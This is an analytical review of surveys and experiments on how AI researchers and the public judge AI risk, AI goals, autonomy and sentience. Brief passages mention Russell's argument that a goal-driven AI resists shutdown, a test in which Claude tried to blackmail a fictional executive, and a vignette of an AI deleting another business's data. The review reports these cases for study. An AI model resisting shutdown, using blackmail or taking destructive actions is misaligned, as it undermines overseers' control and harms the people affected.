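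Researchers who were more familiar with instrumental convergence also tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated (r = −0.23). Familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in their answers (the square of the correlation). Field overstates this result when he writes in his conclusion that unfamiliarity "strongly correlated" with lower estimates of the risk.

### Does unfamiliarity cause doubt?

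Field suggests that researchers' doubts may come more from not knowing the research on AI safety than from disagreeing with it. Yampolskiy, whose catalogue of objections Field used to classify his statements, went further in a later survey with a co-author. It sorts doubts "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes that the doubters are mistaken.

Field's explanation is plausible. Someone who has never heard Russell's argument may think that only a machine with a survival instinct would resist shutdown. Learning the argument would remove that reason for doubt.

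But causation could also run the other way. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and some choose careers in AI safety, where they can hardly avoid the vocabulary. Suppose that 41 of 111 researchers believe AI will have no goals, and that none of the 111 has read about instrumental convergence. Then 12 of those 41 read about it, as do 29 of the other 70, who are more worried and so more curious. Even if the reading changes nobody's mind, 12 of the 41 readers (29 per cent) will hold the no-goals belief, compared with 29 of the 70 non-readers (41 per cent). These are the same percentages that Field reports.

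People who are not convinced may also stop reading. A researcher might try one essay on AI risk, find it speculative, and never reach the more technical literature. That researcher would score low on familiarity because of the doubt, so it would be unfair to call the doubt ignorance. One respondent who read an essay for Field's survey complained that it extrapolated naively from a set of data points, and probably did not look for more essays like it.

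All three explanations could be partly right. Field measured familiarity and belief only once, so we can't distinguish between the explanations using his correlations. Knowing when respondents first read about AI risk and what they thought beforehand would help.

About six in ten of Gates's interviewees had not heard of AI alignment. Gates explained the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers meant and that this is dangerous. Thirty of the newcomers, a little over half, accepted it at some point. People who had already heard of alignment were only somewhat more likely to accept it. Unfamiliarity may therefore explain why some researchers had not been worried before, but nearly half of the newcomers remained unconvinced after a sympathetic explanation from someone who could answer their questions.

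Five or six months later, 42 of the 82 people who answered a follow-up email said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Gates did not ask what the effect was and had no comparison group. People who had rejected the alignment argument were more likely to report a lasting effect than people who had accepted it, so many of them probably meant the conversation had made them think.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) also found a link between attention and concern in a much larger survey, conducted in October 2023, of 2,778 people who had published AI papers. Those who had thought more about AI risks gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. This makes the link more likely to be real, but it fits all three explanations. However, in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk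 and found that people's previous exposure to the arguments did not predict how high they put the risk before the talk.

Grace and colleagues also asked to what extent people's concerns about future AI come from misunderstanding AI research. Fifty-five per cent answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Some safety researchers explain doubt about AI risk in a similar way, as ignorance of safety research. Yet when given a summary of Russell's argument that advanced AI gives "exactly what you ask for, not what you want", 54 per cent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Many researchers evidently think that the public worries for bad reasons, but that there are also good reasons to worry.

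The same researchers rated how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits by 2043. Their median answer was at least an even chance for every trait except taking actions to attain power.

### The reading test

A better way to find out whether reading changes beliefs is to decide at random who reads what. Field included a small experiment of this kind. Each respondent rated the nine statements, read one of four texts, and then rated the statements again:

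- an excerpt in which Russell summarises the worry about AI pursuing the wrong objectives
- an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, which is mainly about other technologies
- part of *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, describes a dramatic near future
- a *Wired* article about preventing malicious uses of AI, which served as the control because it mentions neither AGI nor extinction

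Answers moved slightly towards concern afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. Respondents found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. Field takes the small shift as a sign that respondents' worldviews are robust, and suggests that people may be defensive or find it hard to update their beliefs.

The test was too small to support that conclusion. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect that really exists. On the statement that risks are overstated, answers had a standard deviation of 1.19, a measure of how widely they were spread. For two groups of 22, the standard error of the difference between their averages is:

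1.19 × √(2/22) ≈ 0.36

The test would probably have missed a real but modest effect. To give it an 80 per cent chance of detection, a difference would have to be about 1.0 points on a five-point scale. The average reader would have to move about as far as from "neutral" to "disagree" after less than five minutes with one passage. Comparing each person's answers before and after reading makes the test more sensitive. If the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.8, the detectable difference would fall to about 0.6 points, which is still a lot to expect from a short text.

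The texts also weren't aimed at these beliefs. Joy's was mostly about other technologies, and respondents' complaints about the readings included a lack of evidence and careless extrapolation from past trends. People can reject a forecast about computing power without considering whether AI has goals. So the result doesn't show that researchers cling to the belief that AI has no goals, or that reading has no effect.

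### What worries researchers most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London survey that asked many more people a different question. In the summer of 2024, the team emailed nearly 100,000 researchers who had published AI papers, and it analysed 4,260 responses. The response rate was 7.6 per cent. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and the team coded the 3,718 answers by hand.

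Malicious use was the most common main worry, named by 10.6 per cent of respondents, followed by misuse at 9.9, misinformation at 8.8 and effects on jobs at 7.1. Existential risk was named by 3.4 per cent, and alignment and control by 4.0 per cent. Adding the answers about advanced AI, human disempowerment and unspecified safety fears to these two categories brings the total to at most 12 per cent.

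In Karanam's survey, 3.4 per cent of respondents named existential risk as their greatest worry. This is compatible with 77 per cent of Field's respondents thinking that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, because people can be concerned about a risk that isn't their greatest worry. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers its title question with "Our survey suggests not". This goes too far, because the survey didn't ask the other 96.6 per cent whether existential risk also worried them. Karanam does acknowledge that the figure "doesn't tell the full story".

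Both samples suggest that most AI researchers are not preoccupied with extinction. Only 9 per cent of the larger sample thought that AI's risks outweigh its benefits, and 43 per cent of Field's thought that catastrophic risks are overstated. In both, some respondents worried more about the people using AI than about AI itself. One of Field's respondents wrote that the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". One respondent to the University College London survey was far more afraid of what people would do with "stupid" AI than of a rogue superintelligence.

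O'Donovan and colleagues did not ask about goals or shutdown, so the two samples can't confirm each other on either topic. A few of their respondents volunteered something like the everyday argument. One had no worries because AI is "just a software". Another worried that people fail to see that current AI is "a fancy description of various statistical methods". Experts evidently say such things too, though they may have in mind a specific limit of current systems.

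Expectations about AGI were associated with concern in both surveys. About half of the respondents to the University College London survey considered AGI inevitable, and 5 per cent of them named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 per cent of those who did not consider it inevitable. In Field's survey, the belief that AGI is too far away to worry about was highly correlated with other beliefs. Gates's interviewees were also more willing to accept the arguments about alignment and shutdown if they thought AGI would happen. This suggests another explanation for the link between familiarity and concern. People who expect AGI have more reason to read and worry about it, so familiarity and concern would go together even if neither caused the other.

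O'Donovan and colleagues are wary of ignorance as an explanation. They point out that scientists and policymakers have often blamed public mistrust of new technologies on misunderstanding, an explanation that social research has found flawed. That research is about public mistrust, so it doesn't refute Field's explanation of why experts are not more worried, but it is a good reason to ask for stronger evidence than a correlation.

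All of these surveys are also dated. The London team finished collecting answers in July 2024, before AI agents were in wide use, and researchers who then thought AGI too distant to matter may think differently now. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, from universities and from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that this automation would lead to explosive growth, and it is hard to attribute that disagreement to either group's ignorance of AI.

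## An experiment that separates autonomy from feeling

Field's survey showed which beliefs AI researchers tend to hold together, but not whether changing one belief changes another. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* by giving people different descriptions of the same invented assistant and comparing their reactions. Some people read that it chose its own goals, some that it had feelings, and others that it had both or neither. People commonly argue that AI lacks goals because it lacks feelings, and the results suggest why many find that inference natural.

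### Agency and experience

Psychologists use the term "mind perception" for the mental capacities that people attribute to something, rightly or wrongly. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) analysed 2,399 online surveys about thirteen characters, including a frog, a five-year-old girl, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey was about one capacity. In the survey on pain, for instance, respondents compared every pair of characters and judged which was more capable of feeling it.

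The eighteen capacities fell into two groups. Characters that ranked high for hunger also ranked high for fear, pain and pleasure, and the researchers called this dimension experience. Characters that ranked high for self-control also tended to rank high for memory, planning and telling right from wrong, and the researchers called this dimension agency. Respondents gave God a lot of agency but little experience. People could also already think of a machine as planning without feeling. Respondents placed Kismet's agency between a young chimpanzee's and a five-year-old child's, and its experience at about the level of a dead person's (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025, *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*).

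Two of the capacities, planning and desire, roughly match the functional and felt senses of "goal". The question on planning, reproduced in *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), was about making plans and working toward a goal. The question on desire was about "longing or hoping for things". A loading measures how closely a capacity follows a dimension, with a maximum of 1. Planning loaded mainly on agency, at 0.82, compared with 0.55 on experience. Desire had a higher loading on experience (0.76) than on agency (0.64).

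Ladak and colleagues adapted these questions for a study of 975 Americans, who rated AI systems, animals and objects from 0 to 100. They measured agency by asking to what extent each can "make plans and work towards goals" and exercise self-control, and experience by asking about pain and pleasure. People gave every AI system more agency than inanimate objects. Among them, Cicero, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, scored highest, about the same as a chicken. On pleasure and pain, ChatGPT scored about the same as a rock.

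### Desires go with hunger, and goals with memory

The two dimensions may better describe how people compare characters than how they think about minds. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, pointed out that each of the original respondents had considered only one capacity at a time. In their own first study, they had 405 people each rate either a beetle or a robot on forty capacities, then looked at which capacities the same person tended to grant or deny together.

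The mental capacities fell into three groups, labeled body, heart and mind. Having desires and free will belonged with hunger and pain in the body group. Working toward a goal belonged with seeing and remembering in the mind group, and had almost no connection with the body group (a loading of 0.09, compared with 0.70 for having desires). Having intentions was spread across all three groups. The same pattern appeared in three further studies.

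This may help explain what people mean when they deny that AI has goals. Someone who thinks a robot cannot feel hunger or pain will probably also deny that it has desires or free will, but may readily agree that it can work toward a goal. The finding also makes surveys about whether an AI assistant "has intentions", such as Verasight's, harder to interpret, because people associate intentions with all three groups. However, Weisman and colleagues collected their data in late 2015 and early 2016, when few people had talked to anything like a modern chatbot.

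### An assistant called Corion

Pauketat and colleagues began with three pilot studies of 374 Americans. In the first, participants defined autonomy in terms of independence, freedom, decision-making and control, and sentience in terms of feeling, thinking, awareness and consciousness. In the second, participants ranked the capacities that belong to each. Free will appeared under both. Their idea of sentience was broader than the usual academic one because it included self-awareness and human-like intelligence as well as pleasure and pain. The third pilot tested the descriptions for the main experiments.

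Those descriptions were about Corion, a "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information. Each consisted of seven statements and a short story about a cool breeze.

| Description | One of the statements | What happened when the breeze cooled the room |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | "can turn themselves on at any time" | Corion turned itself on and changed its goal from doing calculations to reading about wind and heat |
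| Not autonomous | "cannot turn themselves on ever" | Corion stayed off until someone turned it on for a new calculation |
| Sentient | "has unlimited sensing capacities" | Corion felt intense pleasure and stayed content for a long time |
| Not sentient | "does not have moods or emotions" | Corion felt nothing |

The four experiments had 2,702 participants, all Americans recruited through Prolific, and the researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting data. Experiment 1 varied only autonomy and Experiment 2 only sentience. Experiments 3 and 4 varied both, and each participant read about one of the four resulting versions of Corion. Experiment 4 left out the labels "autonomy" and "sentience" in case they brought other ideas to mind.

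Everyone then read about a day when Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime. Afterwards they rated, from 0 to 100, how much Corion had capacities such as "to decide their own goals" (perceived autonomy) and "to feel pain" (perceived sentience). They also answered questions about AI in general, including whether it deserves fair treatment and whether governments should ban some advanced kinds. The measure of threat was the average of their ratings, from 1 to 7, of three statements such as "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people".

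The threat questions were about AI as a whole, not Corion. A person might find Corion alarming without changing their opinion of AI, so we should expect any effect on this measure to be small. The quoted statement is also much milder than a warning about extinction.

### Which description made AI seem more threatening

Pauketat and colleagues conclude that autonomy increased perceived threat more than sentience did. The table gives the main effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. For Experiments 3 and 4, d is approximately 2√(F/N), where F is the published test statistic and N is the number of people.

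| Experiment | People | Autonomy on threat | Sentience on threat | Autonomy on perceived sentience | Sentience on perceived autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 0.28 | not varied | 1.30 | not varied |
| 2 | 256 | not varied | 0.32 | not varied | 1.64 |
| 3 | 741 | 0.24 | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 1,451 | 0.11 | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.24 | 0.42 |

Autonomy raised perceived threat in all three experiments that varied it, while sentience did so in only one of three, Experiment 2. Sentience's effect there was slightly larger than autonomy's effect in Experiment 1, so the evidence that the two differ comes from Experiments 3 and 4.

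The evidence that autonomy raises threat more than sentience does is suggestive but not strong. Weighted by the number of people, the average effect on threat is about 0.16 for autonomy and at most 0.08 for sentience. The published statistics for the two non-significant results give their size but not their direction, so the gap between the averages could be from 0.09 to 0.17, with a margin of error of about 0.11.

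Another weakness of Experiment 4 is that it excluded far more people from one group than from the others. Excluding people who fail an attention check is normal, but here it removed 114 people, about 23 per cent, from the group that had read that Corion was neither autonomous nor sentient, compared with 2 to 6 per cent from each of the other groups. The remaining groups may therefore have differed in more than what they had read. The effect of autonomy on threat was only just significant (p = 0.043), so it could easily depend on who was excluded.

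The combined analysis of all four experiments gives a larger average effect for sentience (0.90) than for autonomy (0.70), but this doesn't contradict the result on threat. The figures average 42 effects on seven outcomes, including how much of a mind people saw in Corion and how much moral consideration they thought AI deserves. Sentience had a large effect on perceived mind in particular, so its higher average doesn't show that people find a feeling AI more frightening than an autonomous one.

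People who felt more threatened were also more likely to support bans on advanced AI, but describing Corion as autonomous did not increase support for bans in any experiment. Describing Corion as sentient increased support in Experiment 2, reduced it in Experiment 3 and made no difference in Experiment 4. A single story about an office assistant probably isn't enough to change people's minds about a global ban.

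### Feeling as a clue to autonomy

Describing Corion as sentient also raised its perceived autonomy more than describing it as autonomous raised its perceived sentience. In Experiment 2, participants read nothing about whether Corion was autonomous, but those who read that it had feelings rated its autonomy about 37 points higher on the 100-point scale than those who read that it had none. In Experiment 1, reading that Corion was autonomous raised its perceived sentience by about 30 points.

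Both effects were much smaller in Experiments 3 and 4, where participants read about both capacities and had less to guess. But even after reading whether Corion was autonomous, participants rated it as somewhat more autonomous if they were also told it had feelings.

Sentience increased perceived threat only in Experiment 2. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that people who read only that an AI has feelings assume it is also autonomous, and that the assumed autonomy worries them. In the later experiments, participants who read about a Corion with feelings also read whether it could act on its own, so its feelings gave them less reason to worry. An exploratory analysis of Experiment 4 fits this explanation. Alternatively, opinion may have changed by Experiment 3, which took place after the release of ChatGPT.

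The assumed autonomy might explain all of the extra threat in Experiment 2 or only part of it. In Experiment 1, a 63-point increase in perceived autonomy came with an increase in threat of 0.48 on the seven-point scale. If the relationship is proportional, a rough estimate is that the 37-point increase in Experiment 2 would add about 0.28. The actual increase was about 0.53, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.93, which includes 0.28.

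### From "it feels nothing" to "it has no goals"

If people treat feeling as a sign of autonomy, they may also treat a lack of feeling as a sign that a system has no goals of its own. That would help explain why the second premise of the everyday argument, that something without feelings doesn't want anything, seems obvious to so many people. They would be applying a rule that works well for animals, which look for food when they feel hungry, and for objects like stones, which have neither feelings nor goals.

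This is an inference from the experiments, which didn't test it directly because they had no neutral group. Every participant in Experiment 2 read either that Corion had feelings or that it had none. The 37-point gap could arise because feelings make an AI seem more autonomous, because the lack of them makes it seem less so, or both. If a third group had read nothing about feelings and had rated Corion's autonomy 30 points above the unfeeling version, most of the gap would come from the denial of feeling, as the everyday argument would lead us to expect. If the third group had rated it only 5 points above, then learning that an AI feels nothing would hardly affect how autonomous it seems.

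The results show that people can accept an AI that is autonomous but feels nothing, a combination that the everyday argument rules out. In Experiments 3 and 4, 558 people read about a Corion that felt nothing and changed its own goals. The description of autonomy raised perceived autonomy about as much for an unfeeling Corion as for a feeling one, and this effect was six or seven times as large as the effect of sentience. The link from feeling to autonomy therefore looks more like a default assumption that people use when they lack better information than like a firm conviction. But this combination is easier to accept in a story about an imaginary assistant than in ChatGPT.

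Even if an AI system feels nothing, it doesn't follow that it has no goals. The chess program steers towards checkmate without, as far as anyone knows, feeling anything. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* examines the four main theories of intrinsic desire (wanting something for its own sake) and finds good reasons overall to accept that realistic AI systems can have such desires, or at least to take the idea seriously. It attributes minds to these systems only in a minimal sense that doesn't require conscious states or emotions. People who hold that desire requires consciousness would reject this.

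These experiments also describe more autonomy than AI risk requires. Corion turns itself on and replaces its goal with one it prefers. Russell's coffee robot never changes its goal, and it resists being switched off because it keeps pursuing the one it was given. Someone who correctly believes that an AI doesn't choose its own goals might wrongly conclude that it has no goal that could bring it into conflict with people.

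### Whether people expect a feeling AI to be more dangerous

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers. In the survey, an AI system counted as having subjective experience if it had its own point of view on the world, from which it could perceive things or feel, for example, pleasure or pain. Among the public, 59 per cent agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it, and 14 per cent disagreed. Among the researchers, 46 per cent agreed and 25 per cent disagreed.

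These answers seem to conflict with Experiments 3 and 4, in which sentience had no clear effect on perceived threat. But Dreksler and colleagues' question did not say whether the two kinds of system were equally autonomous. Respondents could have imagined that the system that had experiences was also more independent, as participants in Experiment 2 seem to have done. The question also made the comparison explicit, whereas each participant in the experiments saw only one version of Corion.

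The median estimate of the chance that AI in 2024 had subjective experience was 5 per cent among the public and 1 per cent among researchers. Someone who thinks that experience makes AI more dangerous, and that today's AI lacks it, has a reason to worry less about today's AI. This argument is more modest than the everyday one because it concludes only that today's AI is less dangerous, not that it is safe. Dreksler and colleagues did not ask how dangerous people considered a system without experience, so their survey can't show how many people conclude that such a system is safe.

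Some people who believe that AI feels nothing may conclude that it will never be able to do certain jobs, as well as that it has no goals. A majority of the public thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. There was no task in the survey for which a majority of researchers thought this. The conclusion about ability is easier to check than the one about goals, because people can see whether AI systems do the work.

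The researchers' answers are a little surprising given Field's survey, in which beliefs about AI welfare were almost unrelated to beliefs about risk. Perhaps researchers agree, when asked, that feeling would add to the danger, but do not rely on this when they judge the risk from systems they expect to feel nothing.

### Mock jurors and machines that "work towards goals"

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (November 2026) asked people directly about AI's ability to pursue goals. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, they gave 199 American graduates accounts of accidents involving generative AI and asked them to divide the fault among the victim, the user, the company and the AI system. In one account, an AI system that was supposed to fix a slow website deleted another business's data. At the end, participants rated the AI systems they use in their own lives on Ladak and colleagues' four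 questions, including how far such systems can "make plans and work towards goals".

Sixty-six per cent of participants gave AI the lowest possible score for both pain and pleasure. Participants' answers about planning and self-control, the two questions in the agency measure, were less closely related. The published reliability of a two-question scale, R, implies a correlation of R/(2 − R) between the two answers, which is about 0.43 for planning and self-control (R = 0.60) and 0.85 for pain and pleasure (R = 0.92). Many people evidently distinguish a system that can work towards a goal from one that can restrain itself. Nguyen and colleagues combined the two answers into a single agency score, which hides this distinction.

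About 36 per cent of participants assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one account. One of them gave it 65 per cent of the blame for the deleted data because it had not checked with anyone first. But people who saw more agency in AI were hardly more likely to blame it, with a correlation of 0.12 and a confidence interval that included zero. The agency questions were about participants' everyday chatbots, not the systems in the accounts, which may have weakened the connection. Blame is also different from perceived threat, since a person can fear a machine without blaming it.

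## Whether descriptions of AI change beliefs about its mind

Participants in the Corion experiments read direct statements about what an invented assistant could do and feel. People learn about real AI less directly, from news stories, advertisements and explainers that present a language model as a program, a tool or a friend. Critics of human-like language worry that words such as "thinks" and "decides" mislead readers about what AI is and increase their fears. Conversely, someone who always hears AI called a tool might conclude that it wants nothing.

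### Machines, tools and companions

In November 2024, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch one of three videos about language models, or no video. None of the participants worked in computing, and all rated their knowledge of AI as basic at most. The videos last less than five minutes and share a narrator, an introduction and an account of how language models learn from data. They differ in their main section:

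- In the machine video, the narrator explains that a language model predicts the next word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. To continue "My favorite summer activity is going to the", it assigns every word a probability and picks one of the likeliest, such as "beach".
- In the tool video, the narrator lists uses such as summarising text and gives tips for writing requests.
- In the companion video, the narrator compares talking to a language model to talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you", and concludes that language models are "social and intelligent beings".

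The researchers based the three videos partly on Dennett's idea that people can explain a thing by its mechanism, its purpose, or its beliefs and desires.

Everyone then rated language models on 40 mental capacities, from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable). The list included having intentions, having desires and working toward a goal, so it covered both felt wants and functional goals. An earlier report of the same experiment, Chen, Kim and colleagues' *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, sorted the capacities into the body, heart and mind groups that Weisman and colleagues had found.

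| Capacities | No video | Machine video | Tool video | Companion video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body (15, including having intentions and having desires) | 1.63 | 1.46 | 1.57 | 2.00 |
| Heart (12, including holding beliefs and feeling embarrassed) | 2.48 | 2.40 | 2.58 | 3.05 |
| Mind (13, including working toward a goal) | 4.58 | 4.54 | 4.55 | 5.05 |
| Average of the three groups | 2.89 | 2.80 | 2.90 | 3.37 |

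The companion video raised the ratings in all three groups. The machine and tool videos made no reliable difference to any of them.

In the later paper, Chen and colleagues regrouped the capacities according to how these participants had answered. Viewers of the companion video rated cognitive capacities 5.00 on average, compared with 4.47 for everyone else. They rated emotional capacities, which in this grouping include having intentions, 2.15 compared with 1.62. Almost everyone denied that language models have physiological capacities, whichever video they watched. The overall averages were 2.76 and 2.40, a small-to-medium difference of about 0.4 standard deviations.

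Chen and colleagues don't report a separate number for intentions, but in an earlier report they single it out as a capacity whose rating rose although the narrator never mentioned it. Their chart also shows that, among people who watched no video, having intentions ranked first of the 15 capacities in the body group and having desires ranked eighth. Working toward a goal ranked sixth in the mind group, where ratings were far higher. People therefore seem readier to believe that a language model works toward goals than that it desires anything, even without prompting.

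### What the companion video changed

The companion video does not test word choice, because its narrator makes claims that the other two videos lack. It also shows the language model as a robot, while the others show a labelled box. The claims clearly had an effect. For the five capacities the narrator mentioned, such as understanding how others feel, the average was 5.12 among viewers and 4.13 among people who watched nothing. For the other 35 capacities, the averages were 3.05 and 2.66. Viewers therefore drew some conclusions of their own, but the difference was two and a half times as large for the capacities the narrator mentioned.

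Some viewers may have repeated what they had heard. The instructions asked them to rate language models using their prior experience and "what you just learned in the video". Such repetition would explain the ratings for the five capacities mentioned in the video better than the ratings for the rest.

Even after the companion video, the average for the emotional group was only 2.15 on a scale that starts at 1. Most people who had just heard that a language model truly cares about its users still gave it little capacity for feelings or intentions. They may well have been right, and the narrator offered no good evidence that language models care about anyone, so it would be unfair to call this resistance to correction.

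People who say that AI has no goals often add that it only predicts the next word. The machine video gave viewers that explanation, and it barely changed their ratings. One reason may be that ratings in the body group were already too close to the minimum to fall much, but this doesn't explain the mind group, where ratings had plenty of room to fall from 4.58 and fell by only 0.04. The overall average differed by 0.09 points between the machine video and no video, with a margin of error of about 0.19, so the video could have had a small effect, but probably not one as large as the companion video's.

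Viewers of the machine video felt more positive about language models than people who watched nothing (4.98 compared with 4.48 out of 7). Learning how the technology works apparently improved their opinion of it without changing what mental capacities they thought it had.

### The replication

Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and ten of the capacities, including having intentions and free will. The companion video again raised the ratings, and the researchers found no evidence that the effect of any video had changed since the first experiment.

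This time participants also spent a few minutes answering eight factual questions with help from an invented language model called Theta, which was often wrong and sometimes contradicted itself. Some used Theta before rating the mental capacities and others afterwards. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who used Theta first rated cognitive capacities lower, at 5.41 on average compared with 5.83 for those who used it afterwards. Using Theta first made no clear difference to the ratings for intentions, free will and the other capacities in the emotional group.

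The videos hardly affected how far people relied on Theta. In all four groups, participants gave the same answer as Theta between 74 and 77 per cent of the time. The one difference was that when Theta contradicted itself, viewers of the machine video agreed with it 57 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for participants as a whole. The companion video had changed what people believed about language models, but it did not visibly change how they used Theta's answers.

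### The same articles in two wordings

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, isolated the effect of wording by keeping the content of a text the same. They edited published articles about language models and about recommendation systems like Netflix's into two versions each. The human-like version describes AI systems as performing actions themselves, with verbs normally used for humans. The plain version describes people using the systems as tools, or uses more mechanical verbs. For example, the human-like version of one article says that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version says that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

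Each participant read three articles, seven or eight pages in all, and answered questions about AI before and after. The researchers excluded anyone who failed a reading test, which left 815 people. Of these, 97 read a different set of articles that openly warned of danger. They were part of a paper on catastrophic risks from the Center for AI Safety, a *New York Times* article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of a test in which its model Claude tried to blackmail a fictional executive.

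Three of the questions asked before the reading and three of those asked after it were about losing control of AI. The table gives average agreement on a five-point scale, with the changes calculated before rounding.

| What people read | People | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | 175 | 3.17 | 2.88 | −0.29 |
| Language models, plain wording | 162 | 3.23 | 2.81 | −0.41 |
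| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 191 | 3.19 | 2.44 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | 190 | 3.18 | 2.49 | −0.69 |
| Warnings of danger | 97 | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 |

Agreement fell in every group after the reading, but the earlier questions were easier to agree with. One was whether AI can influence people's opinions, while one of the later questions was whether humans may become unable to turn advanced AI off. The drop is therefore not evidence that reading about AI reassured people, and only the differences between the groups are informative.

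Averaged over both technologies, agreement fell by 0.52 points after the human-like articles and 0.55 after the plain ones. To assess this difference, Hou and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which divide the probability of the data under one hypothesis by their probability under another. The data were about seven times as likely if wording has no effect as if it has an effect of the size the researchers considered plausible. They also asked about who is responsible for harm, whether AI will replace human workers, whether safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. In the combined analysis, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on one.

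The result is weaker for language models alone. The Bayes factor for views on losing control was only about 2 in favour of no effect, which the researchers count as inconclusive. The published p-value of 0.122 implies a margin of error of about 0.16 on the 0.12-point difference, so human-like wording could have increased concern by a quarter of a point, or not at all.

The subject of the articles mattered much more than their wording. Agreement fell by about 0.35 points among people who had read about language models and by 0.72 among those who had read about recommendation systems. Hou and colleagues did not test this difference, but it is more than ten times the combined effect of wording and would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The questions were about "AI systems" in general, so people who had just read several pages about film recommendations probably had a more limited kind of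 AI in mind. People in Pew's survey also differed in what they took "AI" to mean.

### The articles that warned of danger

The warning articles had their clearest effects on two other topics. Opinion of AI's impact on society fell by 0.40 points among their readers but rose slightly in the other four groups. Confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points, while it rose in the other groups. Readers of the warnings ended up about half a point more negative on each topic than people who read the neutral articles. This is a substantial change for one sitting, and it shows that the experiment could detect changes in opinion.

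The warnings' effect on views about losing control is less certain. Agreement fell by 0.14 points, and the researchers' test, which compared each reader's answers before and after, was inconclusive. But the harder questions at the end would have hidden an increase in concern. Comparing these readers with those who read the neutral articles about language models is more useful, because agreement in those groups fell by about 0.35 points. By that measure, the warnings raised concern by about 0.2 points, with a margin of error nearly as large. The effect is probably real, but it could be very small.

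The warnings barely changed readers' answers about how far users and developers are responsible for harm, or about whether AI will replace human workers. This makes it less likely that their other answers changed just because they had become gloomier about AI in general.

Hou and colleagues conclude that people may be more sensitive to the substance of a text than to its language. The two sets of articles differed in much more than tone, so the experiment can't show which part of the warnings persuaded people. It might have been the blackmail test, Hinton's reputation or the reasoning about power-seeking. Experiments that present explicit arguments for AI risk are better suited to finding out.

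### Why word choice probably matters little

Chen and colleagues varied both the claims about AI and the wording, and only the video with strong claims about an inner life changed beliefs about AI's mind. Hou and colleagues varied only the wording, and views stayed about the same. These results count against the idea that verbs such as "thinks" lead people to see a mind in AI.

This reasoning has a gap, because Hou and colleagues never asked what mental capacities people thought AI had. Human-like wording could have changed those beliefs without changing anyone's views on control or responsibility. Their nearest measure was a writing task, in which participants described a picture of somebody chatting with a chatbot. People who had read articles that described language models in human-like terms did not describe the chatbot in more human terms than people who had read plainly worded articles.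 The data were about 18 times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it did.

Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, comes closer to filling the gap. He gave 529 people a news story that described AI with either human-like or computational metaphors, then measured the mental capacities they attributed to language models. He found no effect. His published summary gives no margin of error, but a rough calculation suggests that if he divided participants evenly between the two versions, he had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.24 standard deviations. He would very probably have detected an effect as large as the companion video's.

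Stone's participants rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots for thinking, but below human adults. They rated its capacity for experience below that of all the others except robots. This is the usual result in research on mind perception, and describing ChatGPT with a different metaphor did not change it.

Changing "the model decides" to "the model outputs", or the reverse, probably won't affect how much readers worry about AI. People who think AI wants nothing also seem unlikely to change their minds if journalists stop calling it a tool, since the tool video didn't lower anyone's ratings.

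### What one session cannot show

All of these participants had been hearing about computers for most of their lives. Even the people in Chen and colleagues' experiment who watched no video had already heard AI called a machine or a tool. Such descriptions may have shaped their beliefs years earlier, leaving little for a five-minute video to add. The experiments measure the effect of one more description, which could be close to zero even if all the earlier ones together had a large effect.

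Small effects could also add up. If each article describing AI as human-like increased concern by 0.01 points on a five-point scale, an experiment with 815 people would have almost no chance of detecting the effect. But if the effects accumulated, 50 such articles would increase concern by half a point, about as much as the warning articles changed opinions of AI's impact on society. They might not accumulate, because people forget what they read and come across articles that describe AI differently. To find out, researchers would have to follow people over months while controlling some of what they read.

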